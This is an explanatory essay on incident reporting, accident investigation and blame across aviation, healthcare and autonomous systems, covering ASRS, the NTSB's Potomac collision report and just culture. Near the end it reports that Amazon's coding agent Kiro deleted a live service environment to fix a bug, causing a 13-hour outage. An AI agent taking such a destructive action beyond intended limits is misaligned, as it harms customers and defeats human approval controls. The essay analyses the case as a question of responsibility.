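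A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from penalties. The FAA can still find from other evidence, such as radar records, that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot can prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

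NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to whoever can act on them. For the holding pattern, the FAA confirmed the discrepancy and promised corrected charts by 5 October 2023. After another alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA shares the lessons with the wider aviation community through a monthly newsletter, research studies and the database. Some lessons have become rules. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, traces the "sterile cockpit" rule to ASRS reports. The rule bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

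By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. These alerts show that the system finds real hazards. Nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no comparable group of airlines that operated without it.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries to identify arrangements that might suit AI developers. The industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

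Mandatory reporting usually applies to severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, which a law can define fairly clearly. Near misses are far more common and harder to define, so most industries rely on voluntary reports of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

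Some companies also use gaps in reporting rules to avoid reporting. Some US states required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data, and some companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The weakness of voluntary systems is that companies can stay out. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run its version, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined.

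Anonymity encourages people who fear retaliation to report, although some still worry that a description of the event will identify them. But it also prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions and makes false reports harder to detect. Confidential systems such as ASRS, which collect reporters' names but don't disclose them, avoid part of this problem if reporters trust whoever holds the names. Willingness to report also depends on whether reports can be used in court. In a survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

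The hardest choice is between learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them. If a nurse gives the wrong dose because two drugs came in nearly identical boxes, the hospital needs a frank account, including the nurse's own part in the error, to prevent a repeat. If the hospital or a court can use that account to punish the nurse, the people with the most useful information have the strongest reason to withhold it. But if the law shields every report, an injured patient may never find out what happened. Companies have the same incentive to withhold information, and Wei and Heim note that some deliberately write less down when they expect litigation.

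Few systems therefore serve both aims. Aviation has several reporting systems, each with its own purpose. Airlines must notify the authorities of accidents, while ASRS and the FAA's other voluntary programmes collect accounts of mistakes and near misses. The voluntary programmes offer a form of just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but not reckless or deliberate acts.

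Information can end up scattered among separate reporting systems. By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had imposed at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Pesticide reporting works better with many participants, including farm workers, doctors, poison centres and state governments, because local systems pass the important cases up to national ones.

### How much goes unreported?

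Collisions between aircraft and animals, mostly birds, are among the best-reported failures in any industry. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 estimate by the wildlife researcher Richard Dolbeer that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. His estimate for all civil aviation, including private flying, was 47% for 2009–2013, according to AINonline (2015). Both figures are well above the estimate in Cleary, Wright and Dolbeer (1999), which put reporting at three major US airports below 20% in the 1990s.

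Bird strikes are easy to report because they often leave a carcass on the runway or a dent in the aircraft, and usually nobody is to blame. Several people may also notice the same strike. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* shows that in 2024 airport staff filed 63% of reports, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%.

Harm in hospitals is harder to recognise because patients are already ill, and a bad outcome may look like part of the illness. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compares hospitals' incident records with patients' medical records to find out how much hospitals miss. In the method it has described, nurses first search the medical records for clues, such as a note about a fall. Physicians then read the flagged cases and decide whether the patient was harmed.

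The latest comparison, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), used a sample of 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers had found 299 harm events among them, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these. The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general couldn't tell whether they had captured the rest.

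Hospitals acted on few of the harm events they captured. The inspector general had enough information to determine what hospitals did next for 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made changes after 11. If they treated the other captured events the same way, only about 8% of all harm events led to any improvement.

External reporting was also poor. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to an outside body, and they reported five. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page includes a September 2025 study that found nursing homes had failed to report 43% of serious falls.

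The figures for bird strikes and hospitals are not directly comparable, because a bird strike is a single, well-defined event, while "harm" ranges from a temporary side effect to a death. Physicians judged only 43% of the hospital harm preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, so many of the missed events did not involve a mistake. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. But some of the missed events were serious, because hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

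Hospitals may have become better at capturing harm events. In 2012 HHS OIG found that their incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of them. The 2025 study's higher figure is weak evidence that staff have become more willing to report, because it also counted other surveillance, including medical record reviews and real-time patient monitoring, and those methods caught most of the 94 events.

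### What does a rise in reports mean?

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a hospital receives 100 reports of medication errors one year and 150 the next. If staff reported half of all errors in both years, the true number rose from 200 to 300. But if there were 200 errors in both years, staff went from reporting half of them to reporting three-quarters. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the hospital has become more dangerous or more open about its errors.

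A falling count is just as ambiguous. ASRS reports dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Dividing reports by flights, patients or hours of use corrects for changes in activity, but not for changes in people's willingness to report.

To judge whether a rise in reports reflects more events or better reporting, analysts can look at events that are hard to overlook. At 338 US airports that serve airlines, reported wildlife strikes rose from 12.70 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, but the rate of strikes that damaged an aircraft barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg. If strikes had become three times as common, damaging strikes should have increased too, unless the extra birds were nearly all small. The FAA concludes that people have become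 better at reporting collisions with small birds, which rarely cause damage.

In the same data, however, damaging strikes became significantly more common above 1,500 feet, where airports cannot easily control wildlife. At smaller airports used mainly by private aircraft, the overall rate of damaging strikes rose by 77%, from 0.26 to 0.46 per 100,000 take-offs and landings. Reporting at these airports has been less complete, so the increase could reflect more strikes, more reporting or both.

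Two overlapping sets of reports can be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose airport staff report 600 bird strikes, pilots report 300, and 200 strikes appear in both sets. Airport staff caught two-thirds of the strikes that pilots reported. If they also caught two-thirds of all strikes, the true total is 900. The two groups together reported 700 different strikes, so about 200 went unreported. This works only if the groups notice strikes independently. Both are more likely to report a large bird that dents a wing than a sparrow, so the true total is probably higher than 900.

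Independent record review is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* used this method and found that the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who were harmed changed little, from 27% in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018. Over the same period, the share of harm events that hospitals captured at least doubled, partly because the later study counted more ways of capturing them. Someone who looked only at the hospitals' own records could have concluded that care was becoming much more dangerous. But record review misses harm that nobody wrote down, and it is slow and expensive. The results for October 2018 came out in 2022, and the study of what hospitals had captured took another three years.

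### Collecting reports without following them up

Hospitals took the idea of incident reporting largely from aviation. Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety investigators, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied the collection of reports but not the follow-up. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and often treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. Airline investigators focused on reports that suggested a new or poorly understood risk, examined them with the people who did the work, and checked that someone had dealt with the problem.

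The inspector general's results support Macrae's argument, since hospitals had investigated only about a third of the captured events that the inspector general could trace. NASA's analysts don't study every aviation report in detail either, but they read every report before choosing which to study, and they can pass a hazard to someone with the authority to remove it. If a hospital persuades its staff to file twice as many reports but adds no one to investigate them, it may only increase its backlog of uninvestigated reports.

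The inspector general tried to strengthen the follow-up as well as the reporting. It asked the agency that runs Medicare to make sure hospital inspectors prioritised an existing rule requiring hospitals to have a programme for preventing patient harm. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

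## Who investigates accidents, and do the findings make anyone safer?

A hospital investigating a patient's death may have to criticise its own managers, and a regulator investigating a crash may have to criticise its own rules. Aviation tries to avoid this conflict by having a separate body carry out a safety investigation, which is meant to prevent recurrence and is kept separate from blame and liability.

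### Investigating without blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators may not apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still hold people responsible in separate proceedings. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. The manufacturer's engineers can advise those representatives, as Boeing's did after the first 737 MAX crash.

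The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise both. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. But its independence has limits. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

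Many inquiries are less independent than this. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US markets, investigated the Flash Crash themselves. In South Korea, the board assigned to investigate the Jeju Air crash belonged to the transport ministry, which also oversaw the airport. The aircraft had hit a concrete structure beyond the runway, and bereaved families doubted that the board would assess the structure impartially.

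The NTSB can't employ experts on every aircraft, so it makes the organisations involved in an accident parties to the inquiry. A manufacturer, airline or union can send technical staff to examine the wreckage and data with the board's investigators, but it can't send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but the board alone decides the cause.

This gives investigators access to the people who know a part best, but those people's employer may later have to pay for its failure. RAND, a research institute, warned in a 1999 study for the NTSB that parties might pursue interests other than safety, and recommended using more outside experts. The board can discipline a party. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines inquiry after the company gave reporters unreleased details.

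To keep lawsuits from distorting the inquiry, the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report in a civil action for damages. Courts may still admit the investigators' separate factual reports under a federal rule quoted by the law firm Alan Armstrong Law. The distinction between the two kinds of report isn't always clear. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case in which a judge excluded an NTSB report even though the party using it had relied only on factual findings.

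### England's protected testimony

England gives witnesses in healthcare investigations more protection than the NTSB gives its witnesses, whose interviews it usually publishes. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body became independent of the health service in October 2023, replacing a branch that had started work in 2017. Its investigators can enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions. In return, the Health and Care Act 2022 makes it an offence to disclose what witnesses tell them, with exceptions for cases such as a serious continuing danger to patients. Anyone else who wants the testimony, including a coroner, must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

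The drawback is that a bereaved family can read the investigators' conclusions but not the accounts they are based on. The English body also investigates only a small number of subjects, chosen for their national lessons, so most harmed patients never have an independent inquiry. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and the government agreed. The move would put the investigators inside a regulator, the kind of arrangement Congress ended for the NTSB in 1975.

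### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the final report.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* reports that the Navy helped investigators recover wreckage from the river within days. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) says the board formed 13 specialist groups, covering subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance. The FAA lost some evidence by testing for drugs late and missing the time limit for alcohol tests.

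Investigators then compared the tower's recordings with those from the helicopter's cockpit voice recorder to establish the sequence of events. They found that the crew had not heard everything the controller said.

| Time before the collision | Event | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The controller asks the jet to switch to runway 33, and its crew agrees | The new approach passed over Route 4, the helicopter's route along the river |
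| 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter that a jet is circling to runway 33. The helicopter's instructor says he has it in sight | Poor reception had cut out the word "circling", and five airplanes were approaching in the dark |
| 20 seconds | A warning in the jet's cockpit announces "Traffic, traffic" | The warning gave no position, and the system doesn't tell descending pilots how to escape below 900 feet |
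| 20 seconds | The controller asks if the helicopter can see the jet, then tells it to pass behind | Someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind that" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet | The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet, but the helicopter's altimeters read too low |

The controller had approved visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch another aircraft and stay clear of it. He was handling helicopters and airplanes together, and 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies. Even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the riverbank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the route's altitude limits would keep them clear of airplanes, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that.

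Investigators also ruled out other explanations. Both aircraft were in working order, the crews and controllers were qualified and probably not tired, and the weather was clear. The tower was below its target staffing level, but enough people were on duty that a second controller could have handled the helicopters.

On 27 January 2026 the board met in public and determined the probable cause, a finding that can include several causes. It first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the route and the available data, and failing to act on proposals to reduce the risk. It also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The US government had already admitted liability in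 December 2025, in a lawsuit brought by a victim's family.

The Army's own report acknowledged failings throughout the system, including the Army's, but called the two broken radio transmissions the most salient factor, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026). The radio failures help to explain why the crew didn't find the right airplane that night, but not why missing a few words could be fatal, so the board's attention to the route is more useful for prevention.

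### What people knew before the collision

Several organisations already had records of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The FAA and the industry pool safety data through the shared programme in the table.

| Record | Period | Close calls | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | Each airline and the shared programme |
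| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | The FAA and the shared programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | The FAA and the shared programme |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet in height | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | The FAA and the shared programme |
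| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet in height | The same | 85, included in the 15,214 | The same |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | The Army |

The 15,214 encounters represent only 1.6% of commercial flights to and from the airport, and in many cases a pilot may have had the other aircraft safely in view. The 85 closest, about two a month, are stronger evidence of danger. But nobody had agreed on how close was too close, so analysts had no standard for comparing this airport with others.

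One common measure even made the airport look safer than average. An airliner's warning system instructs its pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. Between February 2020 and February 2025, pilots received these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid false alarms, the system doesn't give them to descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the figures left out the airspace where the two aircraft collided. The system still gives a simple traffic warning at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record it.

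No airline could have gathered all the evidence. PSA, which operated the jet, saw its own pilots' reports but not the radar data. The Army took no part in the shared programme and had no system for analysing routine helicopter flights. Helicopter operators often didn't learn that they had set off a warning in an airliner, but one that did find out changed its procedures.

The FAA had most of this information. One of its programs searched radar data for risky encounters and flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule rather than how dangerous the encounter was. The FAA also required a yearly review of helicopter charts but couldn't produce any record of one for Washington.

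Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without a large analysis. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and made more proposals in later years. Members recalled getting little explanation of why senior managers had not adopted the proposals. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

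Better reporting alone would therefore not have been enough. The FAA's protections for people who file reports also did not always cover those who spoke up in other ways. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable reporting hazards, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation, and one specialist wouldn't talk to investigators until she had retired. Protected testimony, as in England, might have encouraged her to speak earlier, but it would not have made the FAA act on what she said.

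### Recommendations the FAA can refuse

The NTSB can recommend changes before it finishes an investigation. On 11 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever airplanes were using runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. The FAA had already restricted helicopters, and three days later it removed that part of the route from its charts. The board noted that this went further than it had asked.

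The final report added 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Department of Transportation (2026) allows 30 days for urgent ones. The NTSB rates the replies and follows up on them, but it can't fine the FAA for refusing or write aviation regulations, a power Congress gave to the FAA.

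In September 2026 the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*. The label covers refusals, inadequate alternatives and slow progress, so the FAA did not necessarily reject all 11 recommendations. By then the agency had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. The board found satisfactory progress on seven of its eight recommendations to the Army.

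The main dispute was over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must transmit (ADS-B Out), but don't have to carry equipment that receives the broadcasts and warns the pilots (ADS-B In). The NTSB's simulations showed that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and given the helicopter's direction and distance. The warning they received came about 40 seconds later and gave neither. A warning helps only if the crew notices it, though. The helicopter pilots carried tablets that could have displayed the jet 48 seconds before impact, but they were probably too busy flying at low level to look at them.

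In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing in 2025, an FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In, but by September 2026 it had not committed to writing the rule. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

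Congress could overrule the FAA but was slow to agree on how. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House passed its own bill in April 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported a partial deal in November. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement among four committees in December, but Congress still had to pass the bill. It would require ADS-B In, order reviews of helicopter routes and narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting.

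Poor risk management is part of the problem, along with equipment. Ryan (2026) reports in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that a National Academies committee found the FAA had not consistently used safety data to spot new hazards or check whether its corrections worked. The committee's chairman said the weaknesses in managing risk had continued after the collision.

### Have investigations made flying safer?

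Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. No crash of a US carrier's airliner killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. If such crashes had still been happening once every four years on average, the chance of a 16-year gap would have been about 2%.

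The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the government and the industry set up in the late 1990s, often gets credit for part of this. Its members study accident reports and other data, estimate which changes would have prevented the most deaths, and agree to make them. According to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said at a business aviation safety event that a series of accidents in the 1990s had persuaded government and industry to work together. He also said that legal protection for shared information was essential.

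The FAA says that US airline fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the team's work alone. Some improvement was also likely by chance after an unusually bad period in the 1990s, which included several disasters, such as the loss of TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996.

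The safety benefits of investigation are hard to separate from those of equipment, training and regulation, because investigators rely on all three to prevent the next accident. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required collision-warning systems on airliners. The equipment prevents collisions, but the accident inquiries helped make the case for it, so dividing the lives saved between the two would make little sense.

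The NTSB also investigates private flying accidents, yet private and other non-airline flying in the United States still has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, US airlines would have around 180 a year. Independent investigation therefore can't produce airline levels of safety by itself. Airlines also have two professional pilots, better equipment, recurrent training and much stricter regulation. The comparison is rough because airlines fly different routes in different aircraft, and it can't isolate the effect of any one of these advantages. Randolph says fatal accident rates in general aviation, which includes private flying, have improved but are levelling off.

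The best evidence that an investigation improved safety is a specific hazard removed because of it. After Flight 328, for example, ultrasonic inspections found cracked fan blades before they could break. Such cases can show that individual findings improve safety, but not how much of the long-term improvement they explain.

### Hospitals have improved less

The United States has no hospital equivalent of the NTSB, and by federal estimates, hospital safety has improved far less than airline safety. In the health department inspector general's studies of Medicare patients, the share who suffered harm fell by two percentage points between 2008 and 2018. Each study sampled fewer than 800 patients, so chance could easily explain the difference. The share with more serious harm, such as a longer stay, permanent injury or death, was 13.5% in 2008 and 12% in 2018.

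Other federal data are more encouraging. Noel Eldridge, Yun Wang and colleagues (2022) tracked 21 kinds of harm in US hospitals between 2010 and 2019. Among patients having major surgery, these harms fell from 204 to 130 per 1,000 hospital stays. The rate also fell among patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with other conditions. Hospitals had concentrated on many of the 21 harms, such as infections and falls, while the inspector general's reviewers counted almost anything that hurt a patient. Both results could be right if hospitals reduced the harms they were measuring and made little progress on the rest.

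An independent investigator might not have closed the gap with aviation, because hospital patients are already ill and their treatments and injuries vary far more than flights do. England's experience can't settle the question yet, because its investigators have taken on too few cases for an effect to show in national figures.

### Should recommendations be binding?

An investigator without enforcement powers can recommend whatever would prevent the next accident, even if it is expensive or embarrasses the government. If the NTSB's recommendations were binding, it would have to estimate their costs and consult the public before issuing them, as the FAA does with its rules, and then defend them in court. That could make its recommendations slower and more cautious. Manufacturers would also have more reason to contest its findings. After a later accident, the board might have to investigate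 a rule it had written.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. This is a good record for voluntary advice, but the figure counts a small change to a manual the same as new equipment for thousands of aircraft, and it includes changes that took many years. The FAA closed part of Route 4 within days because the danger was obvious and the change was cheap. For ADS-B In, which would cost aircraft owners across the country money, the board has had to rely on Congress.

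Delay also puts people at risk, which is the main argument for making recommendations binding. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, including ADS-B In, among the factors that contributed to the collision. But making every earlier recommendation binding might not have saved Flight 5342. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, for instance, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In for air tour operators in busy areas, a rule that would not have covered an airliner landing in Washington.

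A more modest reform would leave the decision with the FAA but give it a deadline to either propose a rule or publish the risk and cost estimates behind its refusal. The law already requires the FAA to give reasons for a refusal, and published estimates would let others check them. The same duty could apply to warnings from inside the agency. The FAA's own controllers made the proposals to move Route 4, but unlike the NTSB, they had no legal right to a written reply.

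## Who answers for the harm when an autonomous system fails?

The NTSB can explain a collision and leave the courts to decide who pays. When an autonomous system causes harm, it helps to ask separately which system acted, what caused the failure, and who must answer for it.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was working on a fault in an online service that customers use to track their spending. It deleted the service's live environment to build a new one, and customers in mainland China lost the service for about 13 hours. Kiro had inherited an engineer's unusually broad permissions, and a rule that two people must approve such changes did not stop it. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's access was too broad. The paper calls it a design failure, because Kiro treated deletion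 as a reasonable way to fix a bug and Amazon had never extended the two-person rule to agents. Amazon and the paper agree on what happened but disagree about who had the duty to prevent it, and more logs wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### Just culture

People in aviation and medicine have long disagreed about when to hold individuals responsible for failure. A just culture protects those who make honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly or deliberately, so someone has to tell them apart. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), James Reason proposed asking whether the person intended harm, was drunk or drugged, or knowingly broke a rule that people could follow in practice. If the answers don't settle the matter, investigators use the substitution test and ask whether a competent peer with the same training and information would probably have done the same.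 If so, punishing this person won't stop others from making the same mistake, and the organisation should change the conditions that led to it.

The test excuses any conduct that has become normal. If most inspectors would have put the faint marks on Flight 328's fan blade down to loose grit, the inspector passes, but the test should not excuse the employer who let that habit spread. Negligence law holds organisations to a different standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case in which a court found against a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By that reasoning, an AI developer can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skip the same precaution.

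In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objected that the line between an honest mistake and recklessness is drawn by people and isn't a property of the act. He argued that whoever draws it usually does so after learning how badly things turned out, and holds power over everyone else by doing so. For example, a hospital that judges its own nurse is also deciding how much of the blame to accept.

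The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, supports him. In December 2017 she used an override on a drug cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake at once. The hospital dismissed her, and the state health department closed its case in 2018 without taking action. Prosecutors charged her in 2019, the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Vaught said that nurses at the hospital used the override every day, which would help her under the substitution test. Prosecutors replied that she had also missed a warning printed on the vial's cap, which many of her peers would probably have noticed. Of the four institutions that looked at much the same facts, only the health department decided not to act against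 her.

Dekker proposes that organizations decide in advance who will judge whether conduct was acceptable, include people who know the work, and allow an appeal. This makes the process fairer but doesn't guarantee agreement, and an internal panel's decision can't bind a prosecutor.

### Can it be nobody's fault?

Just culture assumes that either the person or the organisation could have done better. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will produce cases in which neither could have. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience acts on rules that its makers didn't write and can't predict, so neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them. The machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias concluded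 that society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that blame in practice tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She argued that the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases was Three Mile Island, where accounts of the accident stressed the operators' errors even though their instruments had misled them. Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected without warning, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft.

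Matthias and Elish could both be right, because he asked whom it is fair to blame, while she described whom people actually blame. A 2018 death in Arizona tests both arguments.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, in case of a false alarm. It then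 sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez braked just after the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for most of the last few seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's engineers:

- had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk
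- had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, although Volvo's later simulations suggested that it would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Uber's managers had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and they seldom checked the company's video of operators at work.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

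Elish's argument fits this outcome well, because prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. But Vasquez had some ability to prevent the crash. Medsker and Virmani suggest three conditions that human oversight must meet to be more than a legal shield: the supervisor needs to know what the system is about to do and why, needs time to judge it, and needs a power to refuse that is built into the system. Vasquez had the power to refuse, because she could take control at any moment. The car didn't alert her to what it was about to do until 0.2 seconds before impact, which left her no time to judge. She could have had several seconds if she had been watching the road, which was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs help, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Whether she passes the substitution test depends on what other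 operators did when alone, which Uber could have learned from its own video.

Matthias's argument fits this case less well. The software's misclassification of Herzberg may have come from its training, but people chose the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking and the single operator, and they could have foreseen the danger in each. This is the usual reply to the responsibility gap. Medsker and Virmani apply it to AI agents, because people decide the agents' permissions, training and deployment.

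The reply shows that someone can always be asked to answer for the harm, but it does not always show that this person did wrong. Dozens of people may each have made a small, defensible choice, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. A developer may also know that an agent will occasionally do something destructive but not know what it will be. The developer still has a duty to limit that harm, because it can limit a kind of harm it foresees without predicting the exact event. A gap in responsibility would remain for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, but neither the Tempe crash nor the Kiro outage was such a case.

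### Deciding in advance who answers

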